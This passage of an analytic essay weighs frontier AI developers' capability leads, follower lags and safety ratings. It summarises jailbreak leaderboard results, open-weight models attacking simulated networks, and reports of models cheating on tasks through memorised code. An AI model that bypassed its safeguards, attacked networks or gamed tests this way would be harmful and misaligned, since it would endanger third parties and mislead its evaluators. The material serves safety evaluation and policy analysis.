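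Anthropic may have led earlier in 2026 than the records suggest. It offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and Epoch AI lists an early version of the model without a score. Anthropic calculated its own version of the index for Mythos Preview. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, Anthropic combined internal benchmarks with public ones, so the result can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's scores.

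Safeguards can also lower a public model's score. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has filters for requests about cyber attacks, biology, chemistry and distillation. When a filter trips, an older and weaker model can answer instead. Artificial Analysis recorded this on about 8% of its tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that independent testers could not measure Mythos 5 instead because Anthropic had not released it publicly. A ranking of public models can therefore understate the abilities of a company that blocks dangerous requests, compared with one that doesn't.

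### Who leads in dangerous fields

The objection is about dangerous capabilities, which a general index measures only indirectly. The company with the best overall model may not have the best model for breaking into computers. Epoch AI therefore publishes a separate cyber index, which includes many tests that do not count towards the general score.

In figures from November 2026, Journal du Net lists scores on CyScenarioBench, a test of cyber ability, of 76.3% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, 67.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 61.0% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It lists no score for Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is much clearer on this test than on the general index, although GPT-6.2 Astra may have narrowed it.

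But even within cyber security, the answer depends on the test. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 10.2% more software vulnerabilities on one of Anthropic's internal tests than Opus 5.5, the model Anthropic recommends for everyday work, and that the two performed roughly equally on Anthropic's other cyber evaluations. Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 on nearly every general test Anthropic ran, so a higher general score did not reliably bring a similar gain in cyber ability.

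Specialised models, such as the small biological ones that Pilz and colleagues treat as exceptions, are even harder to place. Epoch AI warns that they can score low on the general index even when they are very capable in their own field.

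## How quickly do other developers catch up?

A company that leads for only seven weeks may still be a year ahead of a developer that never leads. The objection depends mostly on how long other developers take to match what the leader could already do.

### Measuring a lag

A follower's lag is the time between its model's release and the release of the first frontier model that scored at least as high. Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The model scores 152.7 in Epoch AI's data from that month. The first frontier model to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.4 and came out on 18 November 2025. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed by 210 days, or 6.9 months.

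The table repeats the calculation for the highest-scoring model from each of seven followers, using releases up to June 2026.

| Developer | Model and release date | Score | First frontier model at that level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Spark, 8 April 2026 | 154.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 3.9 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 151.4 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 |
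| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max, 19 May 2026 | 153.2 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 6.0 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2, 16 June 2026 | 152.7 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 6.9 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3, 7 May 2025 | 134.9 | o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | 7.8 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta, 17 April 2026 | 148.9 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 24 April 2026 | 149.7 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 8.5 |

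Mistral's entry is a year older than the others and less reliable, because it combines scores from two editions of the index.

More training compute did not guarantee a shorter lag. xAI trailed the frontier by less than three months when it released Grok 4 in July 2025, but by more than eight months with Grok 4.3 Beta. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of Grok 4's training compute is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 86 times its estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but Moonshot was closer to the frontier than xAI by April 2026.

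These lags look more precise than they are. The 90% interval for GLM-5.2's score runs from 149.0 to 159.7. Even if the frontier models' scores were exact, the lag could be anywhere from under two months to more than ten.

Small revisions to a model's score can also change its lag a great deal, because the frontier hardly moved between August and November 2025. In the May 2026 edition of Epoch AI's index, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scores 149.9, just below GPT-5, so it trails by eight months. In the June edition it scores 150.7, which puts it above GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, and its lag falls to 4.6 months.

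The measured lag also depends on which dates are compared. DeepSeek's V3.2 came out in December 2025, seven and a half months after OpenAI released o3, the first model to reach V3.2's score. Counting from o3's announcement instead makes the lag more than eleven months. The lag also grows every day until the follower's next release, and by the day before V4 Pro's release, V3.2 was a year behind.

### Published lags

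Epoch AI's averages for open-weight models are shorter than most of the lags in the table. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed by an average of three months from 2023 to October 2025 and four months from January to May 2026. It also found that Chinese models, whether open or closed, trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months.

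The open-weight average is lower partly because Western companies made the best open-weight models for much of that time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* traces the lead from Meta's Llama 2 to Mistral's Mixtral to Llama 3.1, before DeepSeek V3 appeared in December 2024. By its count, V3 came within two points of GPT-4o more than seven months after GPT-4o's release, so some lags were much longer than the three-month average.

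More recent estimates for China are close to the old average. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind the best American ones, across dozens of tests.

The best evidence on cyber attacks, where a lag matters directly for safety, comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concludes that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months.

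UK AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need a decade of security experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and V4 Pro about as well as one released five months earlier. UK AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was released. The upper end of UK AISI's range therefore fits GLM-5.2 but understates how far V4 Pro is behind the frontier.

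GLM-5.2 also shows how much the lag depends on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that it matched GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index 3.4 months after OpenAI released that model. That is half its lag on Epoch AI's index.

### Why 8 points and four months don't match

Epoch AI reports that open-weight models since January 2026 have trailed the frontier by four months on average, and by 8 points. These figures seem to conflict, because the frontier has risen by about 15 points a year (14 in Epoch AI's September edition), so an 8-point rise should take between six and seven months.

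The gap in points is the follower's distance from the current leader, while the lag is the time since an earlier leader reached the follower's score. If the frontier rose at a constant speed, one could convert either figure into the other, but it rises in jumps. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, Kimi K2.6's distance from the leader grew overnight from 6.5 points to 9.9, but its lag grew by only a day. At 15 points a year, the extra 3.4 points equal nearly three months of progress.

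The size of the gap also depends on when one measures it. On their release days, Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 were each about six points behind the leader, or about five months. The average gap reaches eight points only if it includes the weeks between releases, when the closed models improved and the best open one stayed the same.

This still leaves part of the difference unexplained. Subtracting release dates gives lags of 5.7 months for Kimi K2.5 and 5.0 months for K2.6, both longer than Epoch AI's average. Epoch AI may use a looser rule for matching models, such as treating two as equal when the difference between their scores is not statistically significant. Four months is probably a low estimate for open-weight models as a group.

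### How followers catch up

Followers can use much of what the leaders have learned without repeating the work, and some of it is in published papers. DeepSeek described how it trained V3 and released the weights, so other developers could study both the training method and the model. By November 2025, a growing number of Chinese companies were at China's own frontier, according to an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A developer trying to catch up can therefore learn from several near-frontier competitors as well as from the leader.

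People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, including knowledge of what failed, which companies rarely publish. The best example is Anthropic. Its founders came from OpenAI, and its Claude 3 Opus took first place from GPT-4, which had held it for a year.

Better methods reduce the compute that followers need, but some followers have advanced faster than this alone would suggest. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. By the formula given earlier, a Chinese developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would be 30 months behind if efficiency improved threefold a year, and 14 months behind if it improved tenfold. The actual lag is about seven months.

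National totals exaggerate the disadvantage, because a Chinese company can concentrate its chips on one model. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V4 Pro, about a seventh of its speculative estimate for GPT-5. V4 Pro came out eight and a half months after GPT-5 and scored almost the same. If efficiency alone explains this, DeepSeek's methods improved at a rate of about 15-fold a year, faster than three of the four central estimates discussed earlier. DeepSeek's engineers may be very good, or the estimate for GPT-5 may be wrong. DeepSeek may also have had help from stronger models.

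Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is the most disputed form of such help. It saves a developer much of the cost of producing good training material, and companies legitimately do it with their own models. In 2026, American laboratories accused Chinese competitors of distilling American models without permission, which the Chinese laboratories denied (Ahmed, 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

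In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) took the American companies' side, finding that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. It also found that American firms help to supply the data that trains Chinese models, so not all of the help is illicit. "Much" is imprecise, and the committee was promoting a policy of imposing costs on illicit extraction.

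Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence instead attributes the progress to growing expertise and researchers' skill at adapting models to Chinese chips (*US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, The Business Times, 2026). Both explanations could be right, because a company needs capable engineers to make good use of another model's answers.

How long future leads last depends partly on how much other developers rely on distillation. A developer that trains on a stronger model's answers can approach the frontier more easily than it can pass it, because it needs a stronger model to copy from. It also needs continued access to that model's answers. Ahmed reported in November 2026 that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

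Distillation may transfer dangerous abilities less well than ordinary ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a possible reason why a Moonshot model did poorly on cyber tasks but well elsewhere. The explanation would make sense if the leaders' models refuse to write attacks, because a follower would then have few examples to learn from. It is only a conjecture, and a follower that wants those abilities can train for them itself.

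A thief who copied a leading model's weights would skip all of this and could use the model in secret. The theft would not show up in public benchmarks, so the lags above don't account for it.

### Do benchmarks flatter followers?

Benchmark scores can overstate followers' capabilities if developers tune their models to popular benchmarks, or if the training data is contaminated with test questions or answers that a model can remember. Followers may have a stronger incentive to tune their models, since a high score is one of the few ways for a lesser-known company to attract attention. If so, the real lags are longer than the published ones, and the objection is stronger than it seems.

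The best test of this idea is from CAISI (2026), which evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose ones that made DeepSeek look bad. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

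Programming shows the clearest contrast between public and private tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, V4 Pro solved 74% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, which CAISI built and kept private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. V4 Pro also trailed GPT-5.5, with 46% against 79%, on a restricted set of abstract puzzles that developers had little opportunity to train on.

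Another possible reason, besides contamination, is that the public tests are easier, and a test can't separate models that all score near the maximum. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored at least 96% on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests. But on the cyber test, which drew its challenges from an existing platform at Arizona State University, V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. A hard test can therefore show a large gap even when its material is not secret.

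CAISI's result casts more doubt on DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks than on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's scores put V4 Pro eight and a half months behind, slightly further than CAISI does. If tuning to public tests had seriously inflated V4 Pro's score on the index, the index should have given it a shorter lag than CAISI did. The comparison covers only one model, and the two organisations use some of the same tests, but it is a reason not to add several months to every lag in the table.

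Closed models can also benefit from contamination. The security company Irregular tested whether Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, though in some of them it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models. Memorisation makes such scores a poor measure of ability, but it makes a follower look closer to the leader than it is only if the follower benefits more.

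Long tasks may expose weaknesses in open-weight models that short tasks miss. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) that open-weight models can look strong while generalising less well than closed ones. He cites UK AISI's finding that the gap between open-weight and closed models was wider on its simulated networks than on its short tasks. Anthropic competes with the developers Clark describes. UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

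Lea drew a conclusion far more favourable to the followers from a public leaderboard. He reported in October 2026 that the top Chinese models trailed by only 3% on LiveBench, down from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. But a percentage gap in benchmark scores can't be converted into months. V4 Pro, for example, was only 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified but eight months behind the frontier overall. Lea also warns that such rankings shift.

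### Has an open-weight model matched Claude Mythos Preview?

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. Anthropic restricted access to the model, but this would no longer limit who could use its abilities if an open-weight model matched them.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached one of the same milestones in July, only three months after Mythos Preview and shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. On average, however, K3 got to step 17 of 32, while the best American models got past step 28. K3 also failed to gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while the best American models succeeded in about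 half.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, came much closer on that kind of task. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic gave it 410 attempts on ExploitBench and counted 50 complete attacks, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could easily be chance. Anthropic has a commercial reason to warn people about open-weight competitors, but little reason to exaggerate how well they compare with its own model.

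GLM-5.3 is further behind on broader tests. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it is the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, where it scores about as high as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that is January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. Irregular also gave GLM-5.3 thirteen scenarios that required it to plan and carry out an attack in several stages. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

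On this evidence, GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at writing attacks within about four months, but no open-weight model has matched it across the range of cyber tasks. The best closed models have meanwhile improved. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in every completed run, both OpenAI models broke into a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

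The older abilities can still do harm despite that progress. UK AISI and CAISI judged that K3 could already attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself, once someone gave it initial access and told it to. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, though real networks differ from The Last Ones, which has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

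## Do the most capable developers earn the best safety ratings?

The objection's second premise is that the companies at the frontier are more careful than the ones behind them. The broadest evidence is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on their safety practices. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which together set every capability record from 2023 to September 2026, received the three highest scores. The rest of the ranking also follows capability fairly closely, though this may be partly because the most capable companies publish more about themselves.

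### How the index works

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports, safety tests and a survey they sent to each company. They organised it into 37 indicators, each covering a narrow question, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release.

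The indicators fall into six domains. The risk assessment domain mostly covers testing for dangerous capabilities, and the safety frameworks domain covers companies' published policies. Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The other three domains are current harms, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, graded the companies. Not every expert graded every domain, and each decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. They graded against fixed standards, so every company could have earned an A. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. A company's score in a domain is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

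| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | |

Anthropic's score of 2.66 is only a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In existential safety, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed. The experts found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three. These three scored higher because they had published more relevant research and supported outside researchers.

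Because all six domains count equally, a company can make up for poor preparation against loss of control with good marks for privacy and watermarking, which fall under the current harms domain. The overall score is therefore an imprecise measure of the kind of caution that matters most to the objection. Small differences in the score, such as Z.ai's 0.01-point lead over Alibaba, mean very little. The institute also keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much they disagreed.

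### Changes since the previous edition

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since November 2024, and the Summer 2026 edition was the latest as of early December 2026. *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) ranked xAI fourth and Meta sixth. In the Summer 2026 edition, Meta rose to fourth and xAI dropped to seventh.

In the headline announcing its winter results, the institute said that the top performers were widening the gap (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). The gap has grown further since, but only because the other companies did worse. The average for the top three slipped from 2.35 to 2.32, while the average for the other five companies in both editions fell from 1.08 to 0.84.

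Some of these changes may come from changes in how companies were graded. The institute added two indicators to the current harms category, one on serious safety incidents and one on military use, and a new expert joined the panel. For the first time, xAI did not answer the survey, so its rating may have fallen partly because information was missing. But companies' behaviour also changed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the weakening of commitments as the main finding.

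All eight companies released a more capable model in the six months between the two editions, but seven received a lower safety score in the second. The objection depends on the most capable companies being the most careful at any one time, which could still be true.

### Comparing the two rankings

The table ranks the nine companies by their highest ECI score, counting only models released by 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence. The scores are from Epoch AI's June data.

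| Company | Best model | ECI | Capability rank | Safety rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 1 | 2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 158.3 | 2 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 3 | 3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 4 | 4 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 154.3 | 5 | 7 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 6 | 6 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 150.7 | 7 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.7 | 8 | 8 |
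| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 135.3 | 9 | 9 |

xAI's best model is Grok 4.20, which came out in February 2026 and scores five points higher than Grok 4.3 Beta, the later model that represents xAI in the earlier table of lags. On its release, Grok 4.20 was only about two months behind the frontier, so the lag of more than eight months in that table makes xAI look weaker than it was at its best.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree:

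ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of companies and *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The two ranks differ by one place for OpenAI and Anthropic, and by two for xAI and Z.ai. The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/720 = 0.92. If the rankings were unrelated, agreement at least this close would occur by chance about once in 1,500 times.

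That could mean only that three very capable companies are also more careful than everyone else. To see whether the link continues below them, we can drop the top three and rank the remaining six again. The squared rank differences now add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/210 = 0.77. A correlation at least this high would occur by chance about once in 20 times, so the evidence for a link among these six is much weaker. The correlation also depends on Meta coming first and Mistral last in both rankings. Among the four companies between them, it is only 0.2.

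Uncertainty in the ECI scores doesn't change the overall result much. Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba score within two points of one another, which is less than the typical uncertainty in a score. If their true order were the reverse, the correlation would still be 0.72 for all nine companies and 0.54 for the bottom six. Ranking companies by their newest flagship instead of their best one moves xAI down to eighth in capability and raises the two correlations to 0.95 and 0.89.

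The evidence from the previous edition is weaker. Based on the best models available when the institute published it on 2 December 2025, the correlation is 0.71 for all eight companies and 0.2 for the five below the top three. Meta accounts for much of the difference. Its best model then, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 133, by far the lowest of the eight, yet Meta's safety score was higher than DeepSeek's and Alibaba's. In both editions, the same three companies were the most capable and the best rated, but the order of the others is unstable.

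Ranks also don't show how far apart the companies are. Google DeepMind's safety score was 0.69 points above Meta's, or about two steps on the grading scale, such as the difference between a C and a D+. But their best models were half a point apart on the ECI, far less than the uncertainty. xAI, with a failing grade, was less than a point behind Google, or about three weeks of progress at the frontier's recent speed. The best-rated companies were therefore clearly ahead only if one leaves out Google. xAI was seven points behind OpenAI, or five to six months at the same speed.

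### Does the index reward care or disclosure?

The institute acknowledges that a company with excellent precautions would score badly on the index if it said nothing about them. Its staff rely mainly on public information, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and they can't verify what companies tell them.

The five companies that answered the survey, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, are also the five with the highest scores. Answering is itself one of the 37 indicators, and a company that answers can also earn credit on other indicators by describing practices it hasn't published. Google DeepMind and Meta, for example, supplied details of their whistleblowing policies this way. But a careful company might be more willing to answer, so the pattern doesn't prove that the survey produced the ranking.

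If disclosure drives the link with capability, the link should be strongest in the domains that depend most on documents. The table shows the same calculation for each domain. Each figure is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Many companies share a letter grade, so tied companies receive the average of the places they occupy.

| Domain | All nine companies | Without the top three |
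|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Information sharing | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Risk assessment | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Governance and accountability | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Existential safety | 0.84 | none, as all six failed |
| Current harms | 0.72 | 0.12 |

Grades for safety frameworks and information sharing, which largely depend on what companies publish or sign, follow capability almost exactly, even below the top three companies. Grades for current harms, which the institute describes as the domain for demonstrated outcomes rather than commitments or processes, follow capability least and have almost no relationship with it below the top three. Z.ai and Alibaba got a C− in that domain, while Meta got a D− and xAI failed.

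This fits the suspicion that capable companies are better at documenting safety than at achieving it, but the evidence is far from conclusive. With only six companies and coarse grades, a correlation of 0.12 can't be distinguished from a moderate one. The current harms grade is also a poor guide to catastrophic risk. The experts marked Meta down over children's safety and xAI over sexual images of real people, including minors. Companies with large consumer products have more chances to cause such harm, and a company could be careless about it while having strong safeguards against its models helping with biological weapons.

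Safety grades track capability more closely in the domains most directly concerned with catastrophe. Averaging the letter grades for risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety puts xAI fifth, which is also its capability rank. The rest of the order matches too, except that OpenAI and Anthropic are swapped and some companies tie. Someone worried mainly about catastrophe could therefore see these grades as stronger evidence for the objection than the overall scores are. However, the grades rely heavily on what companies report about themselves.

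The link between capability and safety ratings is clearest in safety frameworks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published one, and they are the five most capable companies in the table. But one expert noted that xAI's framework names no decision-maker or oversight body, which leaves its danger thresholds "effectively non-binding."

### Other ratings

SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates the frameworks themselves. It looks at whether a company searches systematically for risks, turns its risk tolerance into measurable thresholds, plans measures to reduce risk and makes someone responsible. The criteria are demanding, but they don't test whether a company follows its framework. The ratings also aren't an independent check on the index, because the institute took its indicators for this domain from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence. The institute's own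 experts did the grading, so the two sets of grades could still differ for a particular company.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers started in 2023, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about how they build and release their models. It is not intended to measure care. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14, and the average was 40. IBM has never set a record on Epoch AI's capability index, while xAI has come within about a point of one, so being near the frontier is neither necessary nor sufficient for openness.

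The two indices reward different kinds of openness. The Future of Life Institute gives credit for publishing the instructions a company builds into its products, signing international safety commitments and supporting regulation. A developer can do all of that without revealing how it trained its model. Secrecy about training can also be a precaution, since published methods help less careful developers catch up. A transparency score is therefore weak evidence of how careful a developer is.

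All these ratings almost entirely miss some of the most important precautions. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their models' weights, so the Future of Life Institute doesn't grade that spending. The institute also says that because it focuses on documents, it may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to observe from outside.

Tests of the models avoid some of these problems, but they can rank developers in a different order. Gray Swan, a safety company, found that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated on tasks more often than xAI's Grok 4.7, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

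### Whose standards?

Raters may also have learned what good practice looks like by studying the leaders. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the first to publish safety frameworks, so an index that gives marks for such frameworks will favour them. The institute also grades whistleblowing policies, which only Anthropic and OpenAI have published. A company that managed the same risks differently might get less credit.

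After coming last, Mistral made a version of this complaint to the news agency AFP, saying that the index's framework doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, as do the three Chinese companies. One indicator asks whether developers prevent users from removing safeguards through further training, which is much harder for open-weight models. But developers do have less control over models whose weights they publish, and a safety rating has good reason to count that. Mistral's position is also weaker because it did not answer the survey, although the institute's president said there were many attempts to reach it.

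The complaint is more persuasive for Chinese companies. American developers usually make voluntary commitments, while Chinese developers answer to regulators who can fine them or suspend their services. Those regulators use official technical standards to judge whether developers comply. The institute says it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to keep their own promises or to follow draft rules and standards that have not yet taken effect. It gave the experts a summary of Chinese regulation in each domain to reduce the bias. The experts still graded Z.ai and Alibaba F for risk assessment and D− for safety frameworks, partly because neither has published a framework.

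The correlation is just as strong among the five American companies alone, at 0.9, which suggests that nationality doesn't explain all of it. Nationality could matter because these five are also the most capable companies in the table, and they might have received higher marks simply for following American customs. With only five companies, though, chance would produce a correlation this strong about once in 24 times, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

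The leaders' own practices can't be the only standard, because the leaders also fell short. The experts criticised all three for lacking genuinely independent reviews of their safety tests, and no company in the index had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people to cause harm. Two indicators instead reflect the institute's own priorities: whether a company took part in the institute's survey, and whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be made safe.

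The correlation also depends on which companies are graded. The institute selects mainly for capability, using a public leaderboard, but it also wants at least one company from each of three continents. That helps explain why it graded Mistral, which is last in both rankings, and not Moonshot, whose Kimi K2.6 scores higher on the ECI than the best models from Z.ai and DeepSeek. Leaving Mistral out lowers the correlation from 0.92 to 0.88. Adding Moonshot in last place for safety would lower it to 0.84. Neither change removes the link, but a sample this small and selective can't show how developers behave in general.

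### Why capable companies might be more careful

If the leaders really are more careful, their capability may be part of the reason. A company with a powerful model attracts attention from governments, journalists and customers, and it can afford to hire people to test the model and study its risks. Much of what the experts praised, such as OpenAI's broad range of risk tests and the top three companies' safety research, requires many staff. A company whose models are too weak to be dangerous also has less reason to do this work.

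Meta's recent history fits this account. Between the two editions, its best ECI score rose by more than 21 points, and it was the only company whose safety score improved. It published a more detailed framework, ran more tests and began to engage with the risks of very advanced AI. But the experts link this change of attitude to a leadership reshuffle, which may have improved both Meta's models and its approach to safety.

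Another possibility is that concern about AI came first and helped these companies become capable. Researchers who take the risks seriously may prefer to work where management does too, and some of them are very good at building models. Alexander's account of the leaders' origins fits this, but Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so the companies aren't three independent cases. Musk also helped found OpenAI and has warned about AI for years, yet his own company received a failing safety grade.

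If success makes companies careful, a newcomer should become more careful as it approaches the frontier, and the objection could still hold after a new company takes the lead. If the link instead comes from the beliefs of a few founders, it could disappear as soon as a company with different beliefs takes the lead. xAI is the clearest case against relying on the first explanation, because its safety score fell by almost half between the two editions while its best ECI score rose by seven points.

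## Do the leaders' safeguards hold up better when outsiders test them?

When outsiders attack the safeguards of different companies' models, OpenAI and Anthropic usually do better than their competitors. This supports the objection's second premise for the two companies that have led most often since GPT-4. Google's results vary with the test and the model. Open-weight models do badly on several measures, and their users can remove the safeguards.

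### FAR.AI's comparison

A *jailbreak* is any technique that gets past a model's safeguards. In FAR.AI's technical report *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same 1,500 jailbreak attempts on flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Software assembled 1,000 of the attempts at random from known techniques, and an experienced tester designed the other 500.

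The attacks sought help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Each attack was tried on eight harmful requests in a field, then on 24 new ones, and had to succeed on at least half in each round before it was tried on all 72 requests in that field. An attack counted as a *universal jailbreak* if it drew specific, usable help on at least 75% of the 72. Anyone who has a universal jailbreak can therefore expect answers to most questions in the field.

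| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, and nearly half did on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also withstood every attack, so the leaders' results don't depend on a single release. xAI's Grok 4.5 was no clear improvement on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but found about as many or more on Grok 4.5 in every other field.

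The cost estimates make the gap look more precisely measurable than it is. Zero successes in 1,000 random attacks means the true success rate is probably below 0.4%, compared with 6.3% for Grok 4.5. The success rates differ by a factor of about 16 or more, while the costs differ by a factor of over 100. The rest of the cost gap must come from other parts of the estimate, presumably including the price of running each model. The estimate also assumes that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools.

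A more important limitation is that Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which take more resources but can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The comparison shows that Anthropic and OpenAI stop non-adaptive attacks that work on their competitors, but not how any of the four would fare against a patient expert. Timm and colleagues also didn't check whether the answers were accurate enough to help a real attacker. Their automated graders missed about 24% of the successful attacks in a human-labelled sample, although the error rates didn't differ enough between models to change the ranking.

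### When one success is enough

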